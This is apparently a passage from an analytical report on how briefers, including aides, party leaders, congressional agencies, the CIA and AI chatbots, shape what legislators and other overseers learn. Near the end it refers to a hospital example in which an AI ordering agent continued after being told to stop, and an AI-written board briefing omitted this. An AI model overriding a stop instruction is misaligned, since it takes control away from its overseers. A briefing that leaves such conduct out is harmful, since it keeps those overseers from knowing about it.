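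Agreement rose by 2.9 percentage points from an average of 73.5 per cent, or about 3.9 more shared votes in each two-year session. The rise was larger between members of different parties (4.5 points) than between members of the same party (1.4 points, which could be chance). Fong argues that this is because a fellow party member's advice usually matches the party line, which the colleague would have followed anyway.

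On average, each legislator had about 46 such sources of advice, counting a colleague once for every committee seat. Fong multiplied this by 3.9 and concluded that cue-taking accounts for 18.4 per cent of all votes in Congress, with a confidence interval from 5.4 to 31.5 per cent. This figure may be too high, because if two trusted colleagues on the same committee swing the same vote, it counts twice. It may also be too low, because Fong studied people who were new to their committees, and longer-serving members may have more influence.

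Fong studied expertise in general, not briefings, but his results suggest that one well-placed person's beliefs can affect many votes. On a company board, a director who hasn't read the papers may follow one who has. Whoever configured the AI that wrote the briefing for the director who read them could then influence both votes, even though the other director never saw that briefing.

### The staffer and the advocate

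The 2016 experiment also tested whether it matters who gives the briefing. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, report that a citizen advocate gave the same information to a separate, randomly chosen group of legislators. He was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and who interviewed its members on his public-access television show. Legislators cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills the caucus staffer briefed them on, 13.5 per cent of those the advocate briefed them on, and 16.3 per cent of those on which neither briefed them.

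Much of the staffer's lead was luck, because the lottery had given him more than his share of two popular bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated that the staffer raised cosponsorship by 4.0 points (standard error 3.1) and that the advocate lowered it by 1.2 (standard error 2.1). Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, and the gap between them is only suggestive.

Their other three experiments ran from 2016 to 2018 in a north-eastern state with a full-time, highly professional legislature. A private college's in-house lobbyist took part in two and the president of a trade association in the third. They emailed research on education funding to randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers counted tweets in support. The emails had no detectable effect. In the first of these experiments, 1.4 per cent of legislators who had received the research tweeted their support,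 against 2.9 per cent of those who hadn't, and in the last, nobody in either group did.

Camp and colleagues conclude from all four experiments that legislators were more open to a nonpartisan staffer than to an advocate or professional lobbyists. The comparison with professional lobbyists is weak because no staffer sent emails in the north-eastern state, so the difference could come from the medium, the legislature or the use of tweets as a measure. The comparison with the advocate is fairer because both men delivered the same content in person, but it includes only a few dozen legislators.

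Legislators at least knew whose side the advocate was on. A briefing from an institution's own AI system would look more like the staffer's work, so readers might trust it in a way they wouldn't trust the people who configured it if they met them in person.

### Honest briefings on uncontroversial bills

Zelizer ran the experiments in a legislature where briefings were unusually likely to make a difference. It was part-time and had little staff. None of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and it had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier. In the next assembly, the share of veterans bills that the typical House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 to 4.7 per cent, which suggests that legislators had relied on the committee for information. The briefings supplied some of the missing information. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a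 US senator's position on Obamacare.

The bills were also easy to like. Only one of the 16 in the first experiment received any votes against it. A legislator gives up little by cosponsoring such a bill, and cosponsorship doesn't make it law. Zelizer often uses the example of a popular proposal to stop students in military training from losing a state scholarship because of their extra courses. It failed because the state would have had to pay for it. Zelizer deliberately kept the briefings too few to change which bills passed, covering only a quarter of the possible pairs of legislator and bill.

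Evidence from other countries may follow. Pereira and Zelizer (2026) registered a trial with 3,500 elected officials in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, titled *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*. But it offers randomly chosen politicians a course on using evidence, so it tests the effect of training politicians rather than changing their briefings.

For anyone worried about configurers, the study's most important limit is that Zelizer tried to brief legislators honestly. He regarded giving them misleading information as unethical in almost any circumstances, and he had the approval of party leaders and the bills' sponsors. His lottery compared a briefing with no briefing. Measuring the effect of slant would require writing two accurate briefings on the same bill, one selecting facts in its favour and the other facts against it, and assigning them at random.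 The critical briefings don't isolate the effect of slant, because they concerned a bill that was in fact flawed, and legislators ought to have responded to its flaws.

Even the honest briefings had a *framing*, meaning a wording or emphasis that favours one reading of the facts. The sample page on the scholarship bill has headings for the problem, the solution and the cost, but none for objections. Zelizer says most of his briefings presented the bills positively. Some of the extra support may have come from this framing and some from what legislators learned, and the experiment can't separate the two.

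Zelizer also had no independent measure of which bills a fully informed legislator would have supported. He suggests that a lack of information prevented about 40 per cent of possible cosponsorships, but this assumes that briefed legislators chose as fully informed legislators would have. A persuasive briefing that left out a bill's main drawback could have produced the same 60 per cent increase in cosponsorships.

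## Who decides which information reaches legislators?

Zelizer's experiments used a lottery to choose which legislators heard about which bills. In the US Congress, aides, party leaders and official research agencies make most of those choices. They work for different people, and even an aide who wants to inform a legislator accurately can mislead them.

### What aides believe about voters

A member of the House of Representatives can employ up to 18 full-time staff. The most senior, the chief of staff and the legislative director, sift information from voters, lobbyists and experts and recommend how the member should vote. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) tested how well these aides know what voters want, using a survey sent in August 2016 to the top aides in every House and Senate office.

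The survey received 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 per cent. Democratic offices supplied 54 per cent of the replies but employed 43 per cent of senior aides. The respondents otherwise resembled senior aides in general, though aides who answer surveys may differ from the rest in how well they know their voters.

Each aide guessed what percentage of people in the member's district or state supported each of five policies: repealing the Affordable Care Act (President Obama's health insurance law), requiring background checks for gun sales, limiting carbon dioxide emissions, raising the minimum wage and spending more on infrastructure. Few polls question enough people in a single district to check these guesses accurately, so the researchers estimated opinion from large national surveys. They modeled how opinion varies with people's characteristics and where they live, then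 weighted the results to match each district's population.

The guesses were poor. Support for background checks ranged from 73 to 95 per cent across the country, but 91 per cent of the aides underestimated it in their own area. On carbon limits, 78 per cent underestimated support. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. According to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, Republican aides overestimated support for the conservative position by between 20 and 49 per cent, depending on the policy, and Democrats by between 5 and 11 per cent on four of the five. (The magazine presumably means percentage points.)

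The "true" figures are also estimates, but their inaccuracy can't explain errors this large. An earlier check found that the district estimates for carbon limits were within about seven points of independent local polls, and 72 per cent of the aides missed by more than that.

Aides' errors in judging constituents' views varied with their own opinions. Aides who favoured a policy and aides who opposed it made errors that differed by 17 points on infrastructure and 36 on gun sales, which suggests that they were partly using their own views to guess other people's. Long experience in Congress made no difference to their accuracy, and a close election generally made none. Indifference doesn't explain the errors either, since most aides said that constituents' views were extremely or very important to the advice they gave.

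Errors were also larger among aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on liberal groups with a mass membership. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used campaign contributions from the relevant industries instead of the aides' own accounts. This is only a correlation, and aides may seek out groups they already agree with. Most of the business groups in the survey also took conservative positions, so the researchers couldn't tell whether commerce or ideology mattered more.

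This can happen without anyone misleading the aides. For *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 senior aides in 2017 and found that offices log every call, letter and email in a database but rarely use polls on policy. Hertel-Fernandez told Columbia Magazine that good figures on district opinion take more time and money than an office can regularly spare. When voters are silent about a bill, aides call organised groups to ask their opinion because, as one legislative director explained, "we want to hear from somebody."

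A trade association can answer an aide's call truthfully for its own members and still leave the aide with a lopsided picture of the district. An AI system that accurately summarised the office's database would create the same problem, because the database doesn't include people who never wrote in.

### Donors and letter-writers

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues included two experiments in the survey to test whether interest groups influence what aides think. The first dealt with campaign donors, a subject on which aides might not answer candidly. Half the aides saw a list of four people who might have given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year: a business representative, a union representative and an aide from each party. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. Aides reported only how many entries applied to them, so nobody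 had to admit to being influenced by a donor.

The average was 2.84 with the short list of four sources and 3.30 with the long one, which added a donor group. The researchers concluded that about 45 per cent of aides had gained a new perspective from a donor group, but the standard error was 27 points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100 per cent. The short-list average means that each of the other four sources had given a new perspective to about 71 per cent of aides, on average. Donors were, if anything, less influential than an ordinary lobbyist or colleague, and the experiment can't show whether their donations contributed to the influence they had.

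In the second, more informative experiment, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill from employees of a large local company, from constituents or from members of a non-profit citizens' group. The researchers randomly varied who wrote the letters, how many there were, their position on the bill and how similar their wording was. When the writers were employees, 62 per cent of aides considered the letters very or somewhat representative of local opinion, compared with 34 per cent when they were constituents and 29 per cent when they were members of the citizens' group.

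The aides' judgment is odd, because employees of one company are a narrower group than constituents in general. A company could apparently exploit it by organising a letter-writing campaign among its staff. But each group had only 17 to 36 aides, and the researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance. They also found no clear difference in whether aides would mention the letters to their member. The survey as a whole measured what aides believe and doesn't show how many votes those beliefs changed.

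### Thirteen hours to read 1,100 pages

Legislators and their aides also get information from their party's leaders. In the same survey, 55 per cent of Democratic aides and 21 per cent of Republican aides rated this information as extremely or very important to their advice. In his doctoral dissertation, *Information Control*, the political scientist James Curry (2011) argued that party leaders and committee chairs in the House have power over their colleagues because they know more about each bill and can decide when everyone else finds out.

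His main example is the economic stimulus bill of 2009. Negotiators from the House and Senate filed the final text at about 10.30 p.m. on 12 February. It had 1,100 pages and 175,000 words. The House began debating it 13 hours later and had passed it by three the next afternoon. Reading at 200 words a minute without a break, a member would have needed about 14 and a half hours to finish it. The House had passed an earlier version less than two weeks before, but the bill had since grown by more than 60,000 words. All but eight Democrats voted for it anyway. (The publisher's page for Curry's *Legislating in the Dark*, the book that followed in 2015, says that the bill passed after 28 hours, which doesn't fit the House timetable.)

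The Republican leader, John Boehner, complained during the debate that not one member had read the bill. Washington Monthly reported that after he became Speaker, fellow Republican Justin Amash accused him of running a "top-down system" that coerced members into voting for outcomes he had already chosen. Being Speaker seems to tempt members of either party to control information.

To find out whether the stimulus was typical, Curry interviewed 30 current and former members and aides and compiled data on about 275 important bills from 2001 to 2008. He had also worked for a House subcommittee in 2007. He found many of his interviewees through referrals, so they aren't a random sample, but they described the methods in detail.

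Control over information begins in committee, where the chair's staff write a draft. They often don't let other members' aides see it until a day before the committee votes, and then only in the committee's office. The aides can take notes but can't take the draft away, and the staff mark each copy with the name of the office it is for. One aide recalled a committee that released a draft 15 hours before its meeting, although the rules required 48. The aide's office had an amendment ready, but the deadline for amendments, 24 hours before the meeting, had already passed.

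House rules also require a bill to wait three days between committee and the floor, where all members debate it. Leaders can waive this wait in the special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate. They can also use the special rule to rewrite the bill, by including changes that take effect as soon as the House adopts the rule. The share of special rules with such changes rose from 5.7 per cent in 1989–90 to 32.9 per cent in 2007–08. A member who has carefully studied the committee's version may therefore be voting on a different bill.

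Bills on the Speaker's priority subjects waited an average of 127 hours between committee and the floor, compared with 228 hours for other bills. One 100-page bill on energy taxes waited two minutes. After adjusting for factors such as how contentious the vote was, Curry estimated that at any given moment a waiting priority bill was about 69 per cent more likely to go to the floor than a comparable non-priority bill. Bills also tended to move faster when interested industries spent more on lobbying.

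Leaders might rush their priority bills simply because they want to pass them. The lobbying result fits Curry's theory better, since leaders who feared rival sources of information would want to give lobbyists less time to supply it. But his measure added up lobbying across every subject a bill covered, so broad bills scored higher, and leaders may have had other reasons to rush those. His figures also don't show how many members would have voted differently with another week to read a bill.

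### The whip's version

After withholding the text, leaders offer their own account of it. Much of this work falls to the whip, the party officer who counts votes and tries to win over undecided members. A whip's aide told Curry that members wouldn't read a 1,500-page bill, and that "we often cherry pick the information". The aide thought this might be intellectually dishonest, but said that members wanted something short and that a few lines amending the legal code would mean nothing to most of them.

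The same aide described how Democratic leaders had promoted their health care bill when most Americans opposed it. They gave members polls on its separate provisions, such as coverage for people with existing illnesses, which had 75 per cent support. Formal models of persuasion describe this kind of selection.

Leaders can also control how easy information is to understand. An aide to an ordinary member said that committee summaries were clear about provisions the leaders strongly supported and less clear about those that might lose votes. A reader would not detect this by checking for omissions, because such a summary leaves nothing out.

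Leaders sometimes shared a bill's details with members, as when Democratic leaders spent days of meetings taking theirs through the health care bill section by section. Several people told Curry that they usually had enough time. Members who cared about a bill could often learn more by pestering the committee's staff, but they couldn't do this for every bill. One member, who was always suspicious of party information, complained that "there are not many independent sources out there."

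In LegBranch's *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources*, Curry says that most members lack the technical knowledge to see what a bill would do even when they read it, and that party leaders control a growing share of the staff who could explain it. Publishing bills earlier would therefore help less than it seems. Members need other experts to ask if they are to depend less on their leaders.

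### Experts who work for both parties

Congress has created its own body of experts, the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress and has about 600 staff. It answers questions from any member or committee, such as what a bill would change, how other countries handle the same problem or whether a proposal is likely to survive in court. It also writes general reports for the whole of Congress. The law requires it to work without partisan bias, and it sets out options and arguments without recommending an option.

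The Congressional Research Service answers individual members confidentially, so a member can ask an awkward question without the party's leaders finding out. But nobody else can check an answer unless the member releases it. The service's general reports are easier to check, especially since a 2018 law required the service to publish them.

The Congressional Budget Office does a narrower job. Congress created the office in 1974, during a struggle with President Nixon over spending, to stop depending on the president's staff for budget figures. The office has to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Its analysts first project spending and revenue under existing law, usually for ten years, and then work out how the bill would change them. The Joint Committee on Taxation, another congressional body, supplies the estimates for tax changes.

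The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the budget office's director for a four-year term. The director must hire staff without regard to party. Like the research service, the office makes no recommendations. It publishes its estimates with an explanation, so supporters and opponents of a bill see the same figure and can challenge the same assumptions. It later compares many of its forecasts with what happened.

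An independent agency can't inform legislators in time if their leaders schedule a vote before its analysis is ready. On 4 May 2017 the House voted to replace the Affordable Care Act without waiting for the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the final version. The office published it on 24 May, and projected that 23 million more people would be uninsured in 2026 than under existing law. Members had some warning, because the office had published a similar figure for an earlier version, but they had to vote without an estimate of what the last changes would do.

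There is little causal evidence on how much these agencies change legislators' decisions. Members choose which reports to request, and there has been no lottery like Zelizer's to separate a report's effect from the interest that prompted the request. Sponsors often rewrite bills to get a better cost estimate, which suggests that they expect the estimate to matter but doesn't show how many votes it changes. The experiments on legislative briefings didn't test either agency's work.

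### One agency closed, one report withdrawn

A third agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, advised Congress on science and technology from the early 1970s until 1995. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary. The paper concluded that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too unlikely to base policy on. President Reagan had made such a defence a national goal, and the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review the paper and then stood by it.

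Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut government, and Congress stopped funding the office the following year. The office had about 140 permanent staff and cost about 22 million dollars a year. Those who wanted to close it said its reports took too long and other organisations could do the work. Some defenders suspected that Republicans still resented the missile paper, but the new majority was also cutting committee staff and other congressional agencies, so resentment isn't needed to explain the closure. The balanced board that had protected the content of the office's reports couldn't protect its budget.

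The budget office faced a similar threat in July 2017. A few months after it released unwelcome health care estimates, some House Republicans proposed abolishing the division that produces most of its cost estimates. The House rejected the idea by a wide margin.

The research service has faced pressure over a specific report. In September 2012 it published *Taxes and the Economy*, in which the economist Thomas Hungerford examined top tax rates since 1945. He found no clear association between cuts in those rates and economic growth, but he found that the cuts were associated with a growing concentration of income at the top. Taxes on the rich were a major issue in that year's presidential election. Senate Republicans objected to the report's methods and to phrases such as "tax cuts for the rich", and the service withdrew it within two weeks. In November, The New York Times reported that the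 service had done so against the advice of its own economics managers.

Some of the criticism was reasonable. A tax cut might take years to affect growth, and a simple comparison could miss that. An agency that wants both parties to trust it has good reason to avoid one party's slogans. But the service could have dealt with these problems in a revision while leaving the original available. In December, after the election, it issued an updated version with much the same conclusions. Democrats had meanwhile circulated the original, so anyone could compare the two. If an analyst decides not to write a report because of what happened to Hungerford's, nobody outside the service has anything to compare.

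### The CIA's 19 reports

On 20 February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 analytic products, the finished reports that tell decision-makers what the agency's analysts think. According to the CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified the 19 after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. Internal reviewers under the agency's deputy director then agreed that the 19 products fell short of professional standards and weren't independent of political considerations.

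The CIA released redacted versions of three of the intelligence reports it retracted. They covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020), and women's role in recruiting violent white extremists (2021). Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision. According to CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026), he said he had been sending such reports back for years because "they contain no intelligence".

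Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed. In a statement from his office, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), he said that intelligence professionals, not political appointees, should make such judgments. The president chooses the board's members. Stabile (2026) notes in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* that they include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman who became known for disputing the agencies' findings on foreign interference in the 2016 election.

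Brian O'Neill, a former CIA executive who used to review the president's daily intelligence briefing, read the three released reports and writes in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that they make clear judgments, cite their evidence and don't tell anyone what policy to adopt. He also argues that their subjects aren't a sign of bias, because analysts follow the questions policymakers ask. Stabile argues that the report on extremism has proved accurate, citing an American woman who received a 30-year prison sentence in 2025 after playing a leading part in a terrorist group's propaganda and recruitment.

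The critics have the better case on the three reports. In its announcement, the CIA didn't identify a false statement, a bad source or a faulty inference in any of them, even though it presumably chose examples that it thought would support its decision. One of the three also dates from President Trump's first term, so they can't all reflect the priorities of Democratic administrations. But Stabile's argument is weaker than O'Neill's, because a prediction can come true even if the analysis behind it was careless. Nobody outside the government can judge the other 16 reports.

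A new administration is entitled to ask analysts different questions, but retracting old answers may teach analysts which conclusions are dangerous. O'Neill expects them to hedge and avoid awkward subjects. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) makes a similar argument about the administration's firings and withdrawal of security clearances.

There is some evidence that this is happening. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, at least two of the analysts who lost their jobs had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, told Reuters that analysts were hesitant to write about controversial topics. He cited an official survey showing that staff had begun to feel political pressure in 2025. That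 was before the retractions, so the survey can't show how they affected analysts' candour. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) describes a more recent survey in which CIA analysts also worried about political influence.

Analysts complained of pressure under earlier presidents too. The Intercept (2024) reported on a study that mentions a 2015 survey at Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East. More than 65 per cent of respondents believed their analysis had been suppressed or distorted, though they blamed editorial disagreements and existing agency positions as well as politics. The scholar John Gentry told the study's researchers that analysts in the Obama years left issues out of regular updates because the results might displease their superiors. A legislator is unlikely to notice that a regular update has stopped covering something, whereas a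 retraction attracts attention.

Officials can also stop sending reports. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported that lawmakers and their staff twice briefly stopped receiving reports from the Director of National Intelligence's office, first after the American attack on Iran in June 2025 and again after the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The director's team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Both interruptions came when Congress had most reason to question the president's actions.

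### Who appoints, funds, instructs and corrects

The people who can influence a briefing are often easier to identify than the influence itself. The table shows who has the main formal powers for each kind of briefer.

| Briefer | Who appoints | Who funds | Who instructs | Who can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member's aides | The member | Congress | The member | The member |
| Party leaders | Members of their party | Congress | Largely themselves | Other members, if they have time |
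| Congressional Research Service | The Librarian of Congress, whom the president nominates | Congress | Members and committees | Its own managers |
| Congressional Budget Office | Leaders of the House and Senate | Congress | Budget law and committees | The office itself, in public |
| Office of Technology Assessment (until 1995) | A board with equal numbers from each party | Congress | Committees and the board | The office and its board |
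| CIA | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | The president and other policymakers | Its director |

No briefer in the table is independent in every column. The research service works for Congress, but the president nominates the Librarian who appoints its director. This arrangement attracted little attention until May 2025, when President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden. The president also appoints both the CIA director, who can retract a report, and the board that recommended the 19 retractions. Members of Congress have complete authority over their own aides, but they can't correct an aide's error about local opinion if they share it.

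It matters who can notice a change to the information legislators receive. The budget office publishes its revised estimates, so both parties can ask what changed, but if a whip's aide drops an awkward fact from a summary, the aide may be the only person who knows.

The company that built the hospital ordering agent could fill in most of a row for its AI briefing system, but it would have more trouble with the last column. The engineer who wrote page 1,912 would notice the omission immediately, but nobody has asked her to read the briefing before it goes to the board.

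## Do AI briefings make overseers less dependent on their informants?

Members of Congress can now get briefings from chatbots as well as from aides, party leaders and research agencies. Both chambers let members and their staff use Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Anthropic's Claude.

In June 2026, a staff member for Representative Anna Paulina Luna used Claude to summarise an amendment to the annual defence bill. He pasted in the chatbot's header with its answer, so the public record of the bill included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, this broke no House rule, and Luna said a lot of staff use such tools. Summaries like this one explain to other members what an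 amendment would do. Without the header, those members couldn't have known that a chatbot wrote this summary.

### Loose rules in both chambers

Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (September 2025) reported that the House would offer its staff up to 6,000 Copilot licences for a year. By December, 150 members' offices had some, according to a hearing record of the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation, and all offices could get them from January. By August 2026, about half of the licences were in use and the House had extended the deal. Many staff prefer other chatbots, so they use AI more than the Copilot figures indicate. One aide told the Post that he had put years of text messages into a personal Claude account.

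House guidance forbids staff to give chatbots constituents' personal information or to use AI to generate deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. Staff who break these rules could in theory lose their jobs or go to prison, but nobody the Post asked knew of a case of formal discipline, and most of the staff it interviewed didn't know the rules. Aubrey Wilson trains congressional staff for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonpartisan non-profit. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that staff at every training session are unsure what is permitted.

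It is unclear whether the House's September 2024 AI policy allowed AI-written briefings on how to vote. According to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, the policy generally allowed AI for internal work that wasn't sensitive and wouldn't be used in major decisions. A vote recommendation is internal, but it is hard to see how it wouldn't be used in a major decision. The Senate's memo on Copilot, which 404 Media published in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot*, is more explicit and lists "talking points and briefing material" among the tool's uses.

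The Senate is stricter about what the software can access. Hemingway (2026), the Senate's Sergeant at Arms, said in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* that every user can have Copilot and either Gemini or ChatGPT at no cost to their office. But McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR, in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, that Senate offices can't use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) quotes the rule from NPR's report. It excludes any platform that can open internal drives, shared folders or email on its own. Hemingway's office plans to review AI agents in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

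This security rule also affects who selects the material for a briefing. A chatbot that can't open a shared folder can use only what a staff member gives it, its training, and what it finds online. If the Senate later approves agents that search the folders themselves, the software will do some of the selecting that the staff member does now.

### How good are the summaries?

The Congressional Research Service has tried using AI to write its bill summaries, with poor results. According to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026), the service's director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that it had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Fewer than 3 per cent of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research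 Service*, she advises members to "go to CRS first" because she isn't confident that AI models can produce accurate analysis.

The 3 per cent figure is less damning than it sounds, because a summary could fail on coherence or relevance without misleading anyone, and FedScoop gives no pass rate for human analysts' first drafts. Some of the models were also probably up to two years old when Donfried testified, which is a long time in this field. The service planned to test five products, including ChatGPT and Claude, in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

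For many bills, the alternative to an AI summary is no summary. The research service has a backlog of thousands of bills, and Wilson blames a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing" that no AI system can meet. The acting Librarian of Congress had said that the service couldn't risk a single invented fact or bad citation. Both positions are reasonable, but for different readers. An official summary goes to every member, so one error can mislead hundreds of people, but without a summary, a small office looking at an obscure bill might know little more than its title.

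OECD's *Ulysses* (2026) describes an AI system in Brazil's parliament that combines a bill, its justification, its amendments and any attached bills into one draft summary, which legislative consultants must then review and supplement. Writing such a summary by hand can take hours or days, and the system is meant to produce it in minutes. The consultants who tested the system agreed on rules for how a summary should begin, how long it can be and how it should take account of the laws a bill cites. They therefore helped configure the system, and unlike most people who do so, they also know the record. The first benefit the OECD entry reports is more uniform summaries. It gives no figures on whether the summaries leave out less, which would matter more to a legislator.

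In the House, amateurs often produce the AI draft of a bill and experts have to repair it. Lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into legal text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report, for which Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. A person who had advised the office on technology said that its lawyers spend longer fixing an AI-drafted bill than they would writing one from scratch. This is one anonymous person's judgment, and the office hasn't published timings to support it.

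The office was busy anyway. In the Congress that ended in January 2025 it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. That would be about 390 for each of the 78 attorneys it had in 2025. The attorneys' average experience has fallen by 22 per cent since the Congress of 2019–20.

Small mistakes can be expensive. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) quotes Politico's example of an AI system that has to choose between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a family's tax by $1,000, but a $1,000 deduction saves a family taxed at 22 per cent only $220. A legislator whose briefing confused the two would badly misjudge what the bill offered voters, and would probably need a tax lawyer to spot the error.

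### The CIA's AI-generated report

Intelligence agencies also use AI to write for decision-makers. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing the report as written without human involvement. Neither outlet said what the report was about, who received it or whether anyone checked it first, so it is unclear how much of an analyst's job the AI did.

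Ellis also said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, which Semafor reported would happen within two years. The coworkers would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, but wouldn't "do the thinking for our analysts". Drafting key judgments is hard to separate from that thinking, because deciding what belongs in them is a large part of it. The Key Judgments were also the part of the 2002 estimate on Iraq that lost its qualifiers.

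In June 2026, the CIA's journal published a warning that AI can influence how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider before they weigh the evidence. According to the article, AI may also steer analysts towards the most common interpretation and leave junior analysts with less of the back-and-forth with mentors that teaches them judgment. The article is a short argument and doesn't measure any of these effects. If it is right about junior analysts, though, a policymaker could eventually have fewer people to ask whether an AI-written assessment is wrong.

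### Research for lawmakers without staff

The case that AI makes overseers less dependent on their informants is strongest where overseers had little help before. South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff in the United States, roughly 60 people who help lawmakers with research and drafting, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). Representative Kent Roe, who is a full-time farmland appraiser and sits on the boards of a utility company and his church, increasingly relies on AI to manage his workload. State senator Amber Hulse, who has no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation.

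Before chatbots, a lawmaker like Hulse who wanted to know how other states regulate something could ask the small central staff, a lobbyist or a better-informed colleague. She can now get a first answer herself without telling anyone what she is considering. Zelizer's experiments suggest this could matter, because his one-page briefings increased cosponsorship in another part-time legislature with little staff. But Hulse and Roe were describing their own habits, and nobody has measured how accurate the chatbots' answers were or whether the two lawmakers voted differently because of them.

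AI also helps with bills that arrive shortly before a vote, as the Washington Examiner reports. An AI system could summarise a text as long as the 2009 stimulus bill in minutes. An aide reading at 200 words a minute could then spend two hours checking 24,000 words, about 14 per cent of the bill. The aide would still miss most of it, but could choose which parts to check instead of relying on the whip's office.

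An office gains more independence if it also writes the AI's instructions. In the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, Bryan Steil praised a tool that Representative Keith Self's staff built. It summarises newly introduced bills, outlines procedural issues and recommends strategies for the House floor, at a cost of less than a dollar per analysis. Self's staff can change the instructions if the summaries leave out what he cares about, so his office keeps some of the informational power. But because the tool also recommends strategies, its users delegate more to it than they would to a tool that only summarised.

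### Questioning an agency's record

Congress also depends on the executive agencies it supervises, because they produce most of the records about their own decisions. When an agency proposes a rule, it publishes the proposal, takes public comments and compiles a record of its evidence and reasons. These records can be enormous. In one recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air, the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

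Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes letting Congress use AI to query the records behind agency rules. A database would hold every major rule with its record, and congressional staff could ask questions in ordinary language, for example which assumptions drive a cost estimate, what alternatives the agency considered, or how it is interpreting a particular phrase in the law. The system could also learn what each member cares about and alert them to relevant rules.

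Suppose a rule costs $400 million now and prevents $1 billion of harm 20 years from now. Economists discount future benefits, and the rate they choose can decide the result. At 3 per cent a year, the benefit is worth about $554 million today, so the rule is worthwhile. At 7 per cent, it is worth about $258 million, which is less than the rule costs. An agency can disclose its rate in an appendix without any legislator noticing that the conclusion depends on it. In Caputo's proposal, the AI system would point this out and show how the result changes under other assumptions.

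Questioning an AI would reduce an overseer's dependence on informants in a way that reading a summary can't, because the overseer could pursue subjects the summary's writer would have left out. Caputo argues that Congress often doesn't learn which interpretations of a law matter until litigation reveals them years later. An early answer from an AI would give Congress time to amend the law.

The proposal has limits, several of which Caputo acknowledges. AI can't make legislators supervise an agency if they would rather avoid the subject or blame the agency later. The answers also come from a record that the agency compiled, so they can't reveal a study that the agency didn't include. And staff have to know what to ask. The board member in the hospital example could have found page 1,912 by asking whether the agent had ever continued after someone told it to stop, but she didn't suspect that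 this could happen. Automatic alerts would help, but then whoever set the alert criteria would decide what she noticed.

It also matters who runs the system. Caputo suggests that Congress's own support agencies could build it, and warns separately that agencies explaining their proposals to the public through AI could emphasise the benefits and play down the costs. If Congress used an agency's own system to question that agency's record, it would still depend on the agency for its information.

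### Depending on the companies that Congress regulates

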